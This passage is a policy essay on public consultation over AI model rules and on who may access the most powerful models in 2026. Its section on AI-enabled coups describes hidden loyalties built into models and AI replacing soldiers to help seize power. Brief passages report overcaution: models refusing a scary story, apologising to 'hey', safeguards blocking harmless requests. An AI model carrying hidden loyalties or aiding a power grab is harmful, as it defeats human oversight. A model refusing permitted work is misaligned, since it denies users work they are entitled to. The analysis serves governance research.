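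Later that year Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, trained a model on rules that came from the public. They recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population in age, gender, income and region (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each.

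Three of the statements were about disability. One was that AI should be accessible to disabled people, another that it should also be adaptable and flexible, and the third that it should be understanding. All three were among the 275 statements left after moderation, in which the Collective Intelligence Project removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and proposals that training could not carry out.

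The organisers then had to decide which statements had enough support. Polis sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, one nearly twice as large as the other. Each statement received a score for "group-aware consensus":

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

Suppose 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller group agree with a statement. About 76% of all participants agree with it, but its score is only 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. A statement that 86% of each group agrees with scores 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would pass. The organisers chose that number for a practical reason rather than from a democratic theory. They wanted the public's constitution to contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's, because they knew that training worked with a document of that size.

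The disability statements passed. The organisers merged and reworded them into principle 14 of 75, an instruction to pick whichever answer is "most understanding of, adaptable, accessible, and flexible to people with disabilities". During training, a grading model compared pairs of answers and chose the one that better fitted a principle, and the new model learned from those choices.

To measure the effect, Huang and colleagues trained two small models that differed only in their constitution, one using the public's and the other Anthropic's. They tested both for stereotypes with questions that don't give enough information for an answer. One might mention a disabled and a non-disabled job applicant and ask which is less capable. A model that picks the disabled applicant is relying on a stereotype. The public's model was less biased on all nine social dimensions tested, and Anthropic's *Collective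 Constitutional AI* reports especially large differences for disability and physical appearance. The two models did equally well on mathematics and language tests.

In March 2024 Anthropic added a principle on disability to the constitution of Claude 3, and credited the principle with reducing stereotypes. This is the clearest case of a participant's idea reaching a deployed model. The change was small, since about half the concepts in the public's constitution were already in Anthropic's, and Anthropic decided which of the rest to adopt.

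The experiment shows that the public's constitution as a whole reduced bias, but it can't separate the effect of principle 14 from the effects of the other 74. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how well a model follows its constitution. More than a year later, *C3AI* (2025) observed that researchers had not yet investigated how well such models follow specific principles. A company could therefore adopt the public's rule in good faith and still not know whether its model follows it.

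Anthropic also did not need the participants' consent to replace the rules they had influenced. In January 2026 it replaced its list of standalone principles with a longer document that explains the reasons behind them, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic unveils new constitution to guide Claude’s behaviour*. Anthropic calls the new document the "final authority" on Claude's behaviour and publishes it partly so that people can give feedback.

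### Newer and larger consultations

Voting on short statements gives people little chance to change their minds. Meta has worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab on a slower method called deliberative polling. Participants answer a survey, read briefing materials, discuss the subject in groups of 8 to 10, question experts and then retake the survey. OpenAI ran a separate study in 2025.

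| Date | Organiser | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Meta | 257 in five countries | Climate misinformation |
| 2022 | Meta | More than 6,300 in 32 countries | Bullying in virtual worlds |
| October 2023 | Meta | 1,545 in four countries | Principles for chatbots |
| October 2024 | Meta | 887 in five countries | Personalised and human-like AI agents |
| August 2025 (published) | OpenAI | About 1,000 in 19 countries | The Model Spec |
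| November 2025 | Meta and five other companies | 503 in India and the United States | What AI agents may do |

Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta for the November 2025 forum, the first that several companies held together. Participants were comfortable with agents doing routine, low-risk tasks but wary of using them for medical or financial ones. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* says they became more open to the riskier uses if the agent had to get the user's approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask about a user's cultural norms instead of guessing. A company could act on these answers, but the forum, which Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* describes as "public consultation", committed nobody to anything. The Stanford lab planned another forum for 2026 with more companies.

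According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, Meta promised in 2025 to disclose more about how it uses the results, and the lab arranged calls to tell past participants what had happened. In its overview of the programme, updated in March 2026, Meta names one product change, a tool that detects speech in public virtual worlds and helps to mute abuse, but no change to a chatbot.

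OpenAI asked people to judge examples instead of rules. Each participant read between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to its Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the model and the participants agreed about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

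The 80% agreement may overstate how closely the Model Spec matches public opinion. As OpenAI acknowledges, GPT-5 Thinking had already been trained on data about human preferences, so its judgments may have matched people's partly because of that training rather than because of the Spec.

Researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes, sometimes with a model's help, and OpenAI's staff reviewed them. The company adopted some for the next version of the Model Spec, postponed others, and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or practicality. It said it was less likely to change the rules that take priority over users' instructions. It did not check with the participants that the final wording matched what they meant. Because OpenAI announced the changes before making them, the study does not measure how they affected ChatGPT's answers.

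Still, OpenAI published proposals it rejected as well as those it accepted. This comes close to answering a recommendation, although OpenAI had no obligation to do it and nobody outside the company could reopen the decision.

### Who takes part, and who sets the questions

A random sample of 1,000 people can estimate a country's opinion to within about 3 percentage points, but none of these samples was quite random. Huang and colleagues accepted only people who had recently read about generative AI and talked about it with friends or family, because unscreened participants in earlier tests had submitted irrelevant statements. OpenAI required participants to read English, and about a third of them lived in the United States.

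People also drop out, especially when the work takes longer. In *Deliberating AI in India*, Serban reports that 1,068 people answered a first survey for a national deliberation on AI. Of the 570 who were then in the discussion or comparison groups, 271 completed the final survey. If the people who left were busier or less interested in AI, the final answers would not represent them.

Organisers of citizens' assemblies have long dealt with this problem. An assembly is a group of residents, chosen by lottery to resemble the population, who hear evidence, discuss it for several days and vote on recommendations. Organisers can reserve places for groups that would otherwise be missing, pay members for their time and provide childcare. Meta's forums already offer childcare and internet access to participants who need them.

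An assembly involves fewer people but gives each of them more time. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 residents spent three weekends on how their local government should use AI, and approved 35 of more than 50 proposals, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. Together they put in more than 1,000 hours, or about 25 each, whereas the average participant in Anthropic's study cast about 38 quick votes. But a simple random draw of 40 people has about a one in eight chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 5% of the population. Organisers can reserve places to prevent this, but only for groups they think of in advance.

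Even a perfectly representative sample of the public can be asked the wrong questions. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, the 2025 forum dealt with questions that the AI industry was already considering. OpenAI chose the prompts for its study. Anthropic's participants had more freedom because they could write statements, but the moderators removed a proposal to keep people with criminal records from using AI. There may have been good reasons to reject that idea, though removing it meant that participants could not vote on who should have access.

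The Stanford lab had academics and civil society groups check its briefing materials for balance, which does more to prevent biased answers than a biased choice of questions. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, which draws on OECD good practice principles, treats the choice of question as part of designing an assembly. An organiser independent of the companies could let members add questions and call their own experts. A company would be less comfortable paying for such an assembly, since members might ask whether it should build the next model at all.

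In the essay *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political scientist Landemore (2026) and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, call for an assembly to take up almost exactly that question. It would represent all of humanity and be independent of AI companies and governments. They think that developers and countries would prefer to slow down together, but that each will race if it expects the others to. Evaluators cannot reassure a company's rivals if the company brings them in and they apply its own risk thresholds. Landemore and Tang therefore call for inspection and a witness that every side trusts.

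An assembly could make a slowdown more legitimate, because nobody could dismiss the slowdown as one company's attempt to hold back another. But the assembly could not detect a secret training run, so it would depend on inspectors whom both the US and Chinese governments let in. Both governments would also have to trust the lottery that selects the assembly's members.

### Minorities and users abroad

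*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that Anthropic's process was a kind of majority rule, in which principles chosen by most participants would govern the rest. But the scoring rule protected the smaller group more than this suggests. Since no group's support can exceed 100%, a statement needed at least 72% support in each of the two groups to reach a score of 0.723. The smaller group could therefore block anything that most of its members disliked.

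A minority spread across both groups had no such protection. If 10% of each group strongly objected to a principle on religious grounds, the principle would still score 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and pass. The votes also didn't record how strongly people felt. Principle 14 helped disabled people because most other participants were sympathetic, and a less popular minority might not get the same support.

Democracies usually handle this problem with rights that an ordinary majority cannot remove. A developer could do the same by giving certain protections priority over any public vote. In *Examining Constitutional AI*, Skeadas, Levine and colleagues recommend that Anthropic cite the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights, and other human rights law, in Claude's constitution. This would give people abroad a standard to appeal to, though the citation alone would not give them a court to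 enforce it.

Anthropic's participants were all Americans, but people in many countries use Claude. Later studies covered more countries. Meta held its 2024 forum in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, and the ninth round of the Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues had 1,103 participants from 69 countries. The project says its survey is not a nationally representative poll, and an average of 16 people per country is too few for one. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign supported by several research and civil society groups, wants such deliberation to become a regular part of international AI governance.

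Developers could also avoid some conflicts by letting rules differ between places. Participants in India and the United States both preferred agents adapted to their culture, and OpenAI has suggested offering several sets of default behaviour. This works for manners, humour or how frankly a model discusses sex, but not for help with biological weapons, because a lenient rule in one country would put people everywhere at risk.

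### Can lay people judge technical questions?

Some results of Anthropic's experiment support the doubters, because the public's rules had effects that the participants probably did not intend. One rule was to prefer the "least scary" answer, and the resulting model refused to write a scary story when a user asked for one. Another favoured answers that indicate learning from mistakes. Asked whether it could learn new things, the model replied that it was designed to learn continuously, whereas Anthropic's version correctly replied that its knowledge did not change between training runs.

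Experts also made mistakes. Anthropic's researchers gave too much weight to training data about harmlessness, which made the first versions of both models so cautious that they answered "hey" with an apology for their earlier harmful responses. The researchers corrected this after seeing what the models did, but participants had no chance to do the same. If the organisers had shown them the story refusal and asked for a second vote, participants could have fixed the rule without understanding how training works.

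Assemblies divide the work in a similar way, with experts explaining what is possible and the drawbacks of each option, and members deciding which drawbacks to accept. In 2016, Ireland asked an assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens and a chair to consider abortion, a question that involved difficult medicine and law as well as deep moral disagreement. They recommended ending the constitutional ban, and 66% of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. This is good evidence that lay people can handle a hard question when they have time and advice. It is weaker evidence about AI, because experts disagree about the dangers and the facts may change before an assembly finishes.

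Opinion polls are faster, but according to *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026), they indicate only broadly how the public might judge different proposals. Someone can tell a pollster that AI needs more regulation without having to choose between a chatbot that refuses too many medical questions and one that answers some of them dangerously.

### What has actually bound a company

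None of the public input experiments required a developer to follow the result. Facebook came closer in 2009, when it promised to follow users' votes on its terms if at least 30% of active users took part. In December 2012 about 670,000 people voted, and 88% of them opposed a set of changes that included abolishing the votes. The result would have been binding only if about 300 million of Facebook's billion users had voted, and Facebook made the changes. A vote of a random sample would avoid the turnout problem, but a company that writes its own voting rules can usually repeal them.

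Elected legislatures have passed laws on how companies' models behave. These laws apply without developers' consent, and voters can remove the legislators who wrote them. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours that it is an AI. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

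Laws change slowly, however, and a legislature could not sensibly vote on thousands of examples of how a chatbot should answer. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* reports that the spec has changed substantially since 2024 as models gained new abilities. Legislators also answer only to their own voters, and may listen more to well-funded companies than to the public. Some people are also losing faith in legislators. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their elected representatives.

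A government that can order a chatbot to be "balanced" may define balance to suit itself, much as a president might influence the commission in the Sanders bill. In the United States, the First Amendment would probably stop Congress from dictating many of a chatbot's political answers. People in countries without similar protection would have to rely on the developer to refuse such orders.

Legislatures and assemblies could share the work. A law could set minimum standards for safety and honesty and require large developers to put disputed questions to an independent assembly every year. Developers would have to answer each recommendation in public within, say, 90 days. They could still reject a recommendation, but they would have to give reasons that journalists, regulators and legislators could challenge. A developer could also go further without waiting for a law by letting an assembly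 fill some seats on a body such as Anthropic's trust, whose trustees now choose their own successors.

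## Who may use the most powerful models

Developers have usually sold their best models to anyone who could pay, but this began to change in 2026. Anthropic kept one model from the public because of its hacking ability, the US government approved OpenAI's customers one by one, and employees of both companies debated whether to release their strongest models at all.

### The case for access and the case for restriction

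The case for wide access is that a powerful model lets its users do things other people cannot, such as design drugs much faster. If only one group has such a model, it can outcompete everyone else and perhaps manipulate or coerce them, and people without the model have no equally good way to resist. The group would lose its advantage if they had the model too, so on this view developers should make it widely available.

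The last step holds only where defence is about as easy as attack. If a company and a trade union both have a model that negotiates well, neither can easily exploit the other. But if a model could help someone start an epidemic, having the same model would not protect other people from falling ill.

The case for restricting access concerns abilities that let one person harm many. A tiny share of users would want to do so, so more users would mean more attempts, and the other users could not reliably stop them. Suppose one user in ten million would try to cause a catastrophe, and one attempt in a hundred would succeed. A billion users would make 100 attempts and cause one catastrophe on average. If only 500,000 employees of vetted organisations had the model, there would probably be no attempts.

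Both arguments can be right, because they concern different dangers. To prevent domination, it may be enough for several groups that answer to different people to have equally good models, even if not everyone has them. Everyone else would still be at a disadvantage in business and research, but far fewer people could cause a disaster.

### Seizing power with AI

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine the most extreme form of domination in *AI-Enabled Coups*. With AI to do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group could take power without the people whose refusals might have stopped it. Davidson and colleagues describe three routes to such a coup:

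- A leader replaces people with AI systems that obey only that leader, for example in the armed forces.
- Someone at a developer builds a hidden loyalty into its models. Governments and armies then rely on systems that appear to serve them but would help one person take power.
- A small group keeps for itself AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, weapons development or hacking.

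Wide access addresses only the last of these. It could make a hidden loyalty more dangerous, because more institutions would depend on the compromised model.

Davidson and colleagues therefore propose other safeguards. Developers would forbid their models to help anyone, including their own executives, seize power, and would let auditors check the models for hidden loyalties. They would also disclose what their models can do and share strong capabilities with several independent bodies. Governments would set rules for their own use of AI, buy military systems from more than one supplier, and prevent any one official from commanding enough of those systems to carry out a coup. These safeguards have to be in place early, since a group that could already seize power would have little reason to accept limits.

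Nobody has attempted such a coup, so the argument rests on what AI may soon be able to do. But a dispute in early 2026 exposed a problem with the safeguards. Gardels recounts that Anthropic objected to the Pentagon using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its contract left broad room for military use. Having several suppliers makes a government less dependent on any one of them, but also lets it choose the one with the fewest objections. Limits on military AI therefore need to be in a law that covers every supplier.

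### Anthropic's restricted model

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. It limited access to members of Project Glasswing, a programme meant to give defenders of important software "a head start" over attackers. Fortune (2026) reported that the members included Amazon, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft, and roughly 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic later invited about 150 more, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

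A head start makes sense for software, because one repair protects everyone who installs it, including people who never used the model. But Anthropic chose the members itself. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic and supply its compute, so it had commercial reasons to include them, although their software is so widely used that any sensible list would include them. Withholding a model can also advertise it. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares the announcement with OpenAI's publicity for GPT-2, an early model it held back in 2019.

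Anthropic had said it would release models of this class more widely once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. Nine weeks later, on June 9, it judged that they could and launched Claude Fable 5 for everyone. Separate AI systems check each request to Fable 5, and pass those about sensitive subjects to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic offered or planned three versions of the same underlying model:

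| User | Version |
|---|---|
| General public | Fable 5, with all safeguards |
| Project Glasswing members | Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted |
| Selected biology researchers (planned) | Fable 5, with the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted |

This is tiered access, in which everyone can use the model but only vetted people can use its most dangerous abilities. It largely addresses both arguments. Its main drawback is that the safeguards catch some harmless requests by mistake, which Anthropic admitted would happen.

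### The government chooses the customers

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

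The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models, including one anyone can download, could find the same software flaws. Anthropic had lost business, which may have biased its account, but the government did lift the order on June 30, after the company strengthened the safeguard.

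At the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to about 20 organisations that officials had approved. Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer" and that this was not his preferred long-term arrangement (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI did not name the customers or say what kinds of organisation they were, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. The strongest version had not reached OpenAI's own "critical" threshold for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026), so officials were using a stricter or different standard. Officials dropped the restriction in early July after further tests, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026).

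President Trump had signed an order on advanced AI on June 2. Under the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government these models up to 30 days before other partners get them, and the government helps choose those partners. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing or give anyone a right enforceable in court. A firm that wanted GPT-5.6 in June therefore had nowhere to complain. If OpenAI said that the government had not approved the firm, the government could reply that OpenAI had agreed to the limit voluntarily.

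At a White House meeting in August, the leading companies accepted a voluntary framework for these reviews. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the administration does not plan to publish the framework. Smaller developers cannot read the rules for getting approval, and they worry that customers will prefer "government-approved" models from large companies.

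### Models that stay inside the company

Some models have no outside users. In August, Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding and other work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic described it as one of many exploratory versions and had no plans to release it.

By November, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies could safely release their strongest models, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources. People inside and outside the companies were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use, or whether to train them at all. Several employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety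 requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic replied that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

Keeping a model internal prevents misuse by customers but not accidents. Unreleased models were responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, for example. Keeping a model internal also gives its owner the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warn about. If the model doubles the speed of the owner's research, the owner makes two years of progress in the time a competitor using the public model makes one.

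Outsiders may learn how far ahead an internal model is only when the company shows its results. For example, a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Anyone can now use that proof without having the model. Mills reports that some people want companies to keep their best models internal and sell products for science, mathematics and business. The public would share in the results, but the company would decide which problems the model worked on.

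Choosing not to train a model prevents anyone from misusing it or using it to dominate others, but only as long as every rival also refrains from training one.

The decisions of 2026 compare as follows:

| Decision | Who decided | Criteria made public | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting Mythos Preview (April) | Anthropic | Members secure critical software | Anthropic announced none |
| Suspending Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June) | US government | None in detail | Anthropic negotiated, but its customers could not |
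| Limiting GPT-5.6 (June) | OpenAI, at the government's request | None for choosing customers | OpenAI negotiated, but firms left out could not |
| Keeping models internal | Each company | General safety policies | None for outsiders |

### Does everyone need the best model?

In its April 2026 policy paper, OpenAI accepts that some systems may need controls for safety. It also argues, in a passage Gardels quotes, that people should be able to take part in an economy built on AI without having the strongest models. What they need, on this view, is AI that is useful and affordable, protects their privacy, and gives them more power over their own lives.

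Fable 5 is some evidence for this. Anthropic reports that the safeguards never intervened in more than 95% of sessions, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed as well as Mythos 5. The restriction therefore made almost no difference to an accountant or a shopkeeper.

A small drug company could lose a great deal without access to the most powerful models. Anthropic says Mythos 5 made parts of drug design about ten times faster for its own experts, while Fable 5 at first passed most biology and chemistry requests to the older model. If a competitor can do ten weeks of work in one, a company without the same tools will rarely be first to a patent, even if its own tools are excellent.

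Price can exclude people too. Fable 5 cost $50 per million tokens written, so a long job that wrote two million would cost $100.

OpenAI's position is therefore right about people who use AI for their own purposes, or who compete with others using the same version, but wrong when a few competitors have a much better model. The developer itself could be one of those competitors. If it keeps its best model for internal use, it could make drugs or software with it and compete with customers who have only the weaker model. OpenAI could make its position more convincing by promising not to do this, or by regularly publishing how far its internal models are ahead of its released ones.

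### Four possible deciders

| Decider | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Knows the model best and can act within hours | Gains money by releasing the model and power by keeping it |
| A nonprofit or trust | Can put safety ahead of revenue | Depends on the company for information and covers only one developer |
| A government | Can bind every developer in its country | May want the model for itself or favour certain companies |
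| An international body | Could represent everyone the model affects | Needs the consent of the most powerful states |

Outsiders cannot easily tell why a company has changed its standards. In September, shortly before it was due to publish its share prospectus, Anthropic said its new models' safeguards would intervene 85% less often on medical and biology questions. OpenAI, which was further from a listing, was then limiting the release of its Astra model, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic may have been correcting mistakes, as it had promised in June, but it also had a commercial reason to please customers.

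A nonprofit or trust can be free of that pressure. OpenAI's safety committee, for example, can halt a release, but that does not help when the danger is that the company keeps the model for itself. Such a body would also need clear authority over internal use and over who may join a restricted programme.

Only a government can make rivals follow the same rule. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set by law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. But a government could also use AI to seize power, and the June order gives security officials access to a model a month before anyone else outside the developer. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would instead put oversight under civilian leadership. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, argues that this would let people see and question the decisions.

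An international body could represent people abroad, who lost access to Fable 5 under the June directive and cannot vote in American elections. The closest precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The agency can report violations to the UN Security Council but cannot punish them, and the United States and China can each veto the Council's response. A similar body for AI would struggle to restrain either country, and models would be harder to track than uranium because they are easy to copy.

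No single body should make all the decisions about who may use the most powerful models. A legislature could set the criteria, and a civilian agency could decide which models need restriction. The company that developed the model would run the access programme, since it knows the model best, and a separate panel would hear complaints.

### Published rules for tiered access

Tiered access still gives great power to whoever assigns the tiers. Published rules would limit that power if they stated:

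- which abilities lead to a restriction;
- who may apply for fuller access, and what they have to show;
- how soon an applicant will get an answer with reasons;
- who hears an appeal, other than the person who refused;
- when the restriction ends unless someone justifies renewing it.

Governments have some good reasons for secrecy. Publishing the tests could help attackers or let developers train models to pass them. But governments can tell applicants the deadline and how to appeal without revealing anything dangerous.

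One useful criterion is how much a model adds to what people can already do. Anthropic is drafting a shared scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for rating how serious a way around a safeguard is. One factor is whether weaker, widely available tools could do the same thing. If Anthropic's tests were right, the flaw behind the June shutdown would have scored low.

Tiers work only while a model stays on its developer's servers, because nobody can remove an ability from copies that people have already downloaded. Nolan's sources say that the August framework appears to leave out downloadable models, even though Chinese ones are close behind the best American models. Restricting a private model therefore mostly gains time, for instance to repair software before a downloadable model has the same abilities.

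OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned policymakers about powerful downloadable models. Researchers and start-ups answer that broad access is essential for competition and science, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic would probably gain customers if governments restricted these models, so officials also need evidence from people who do not sell AI about how dangerous the models are.
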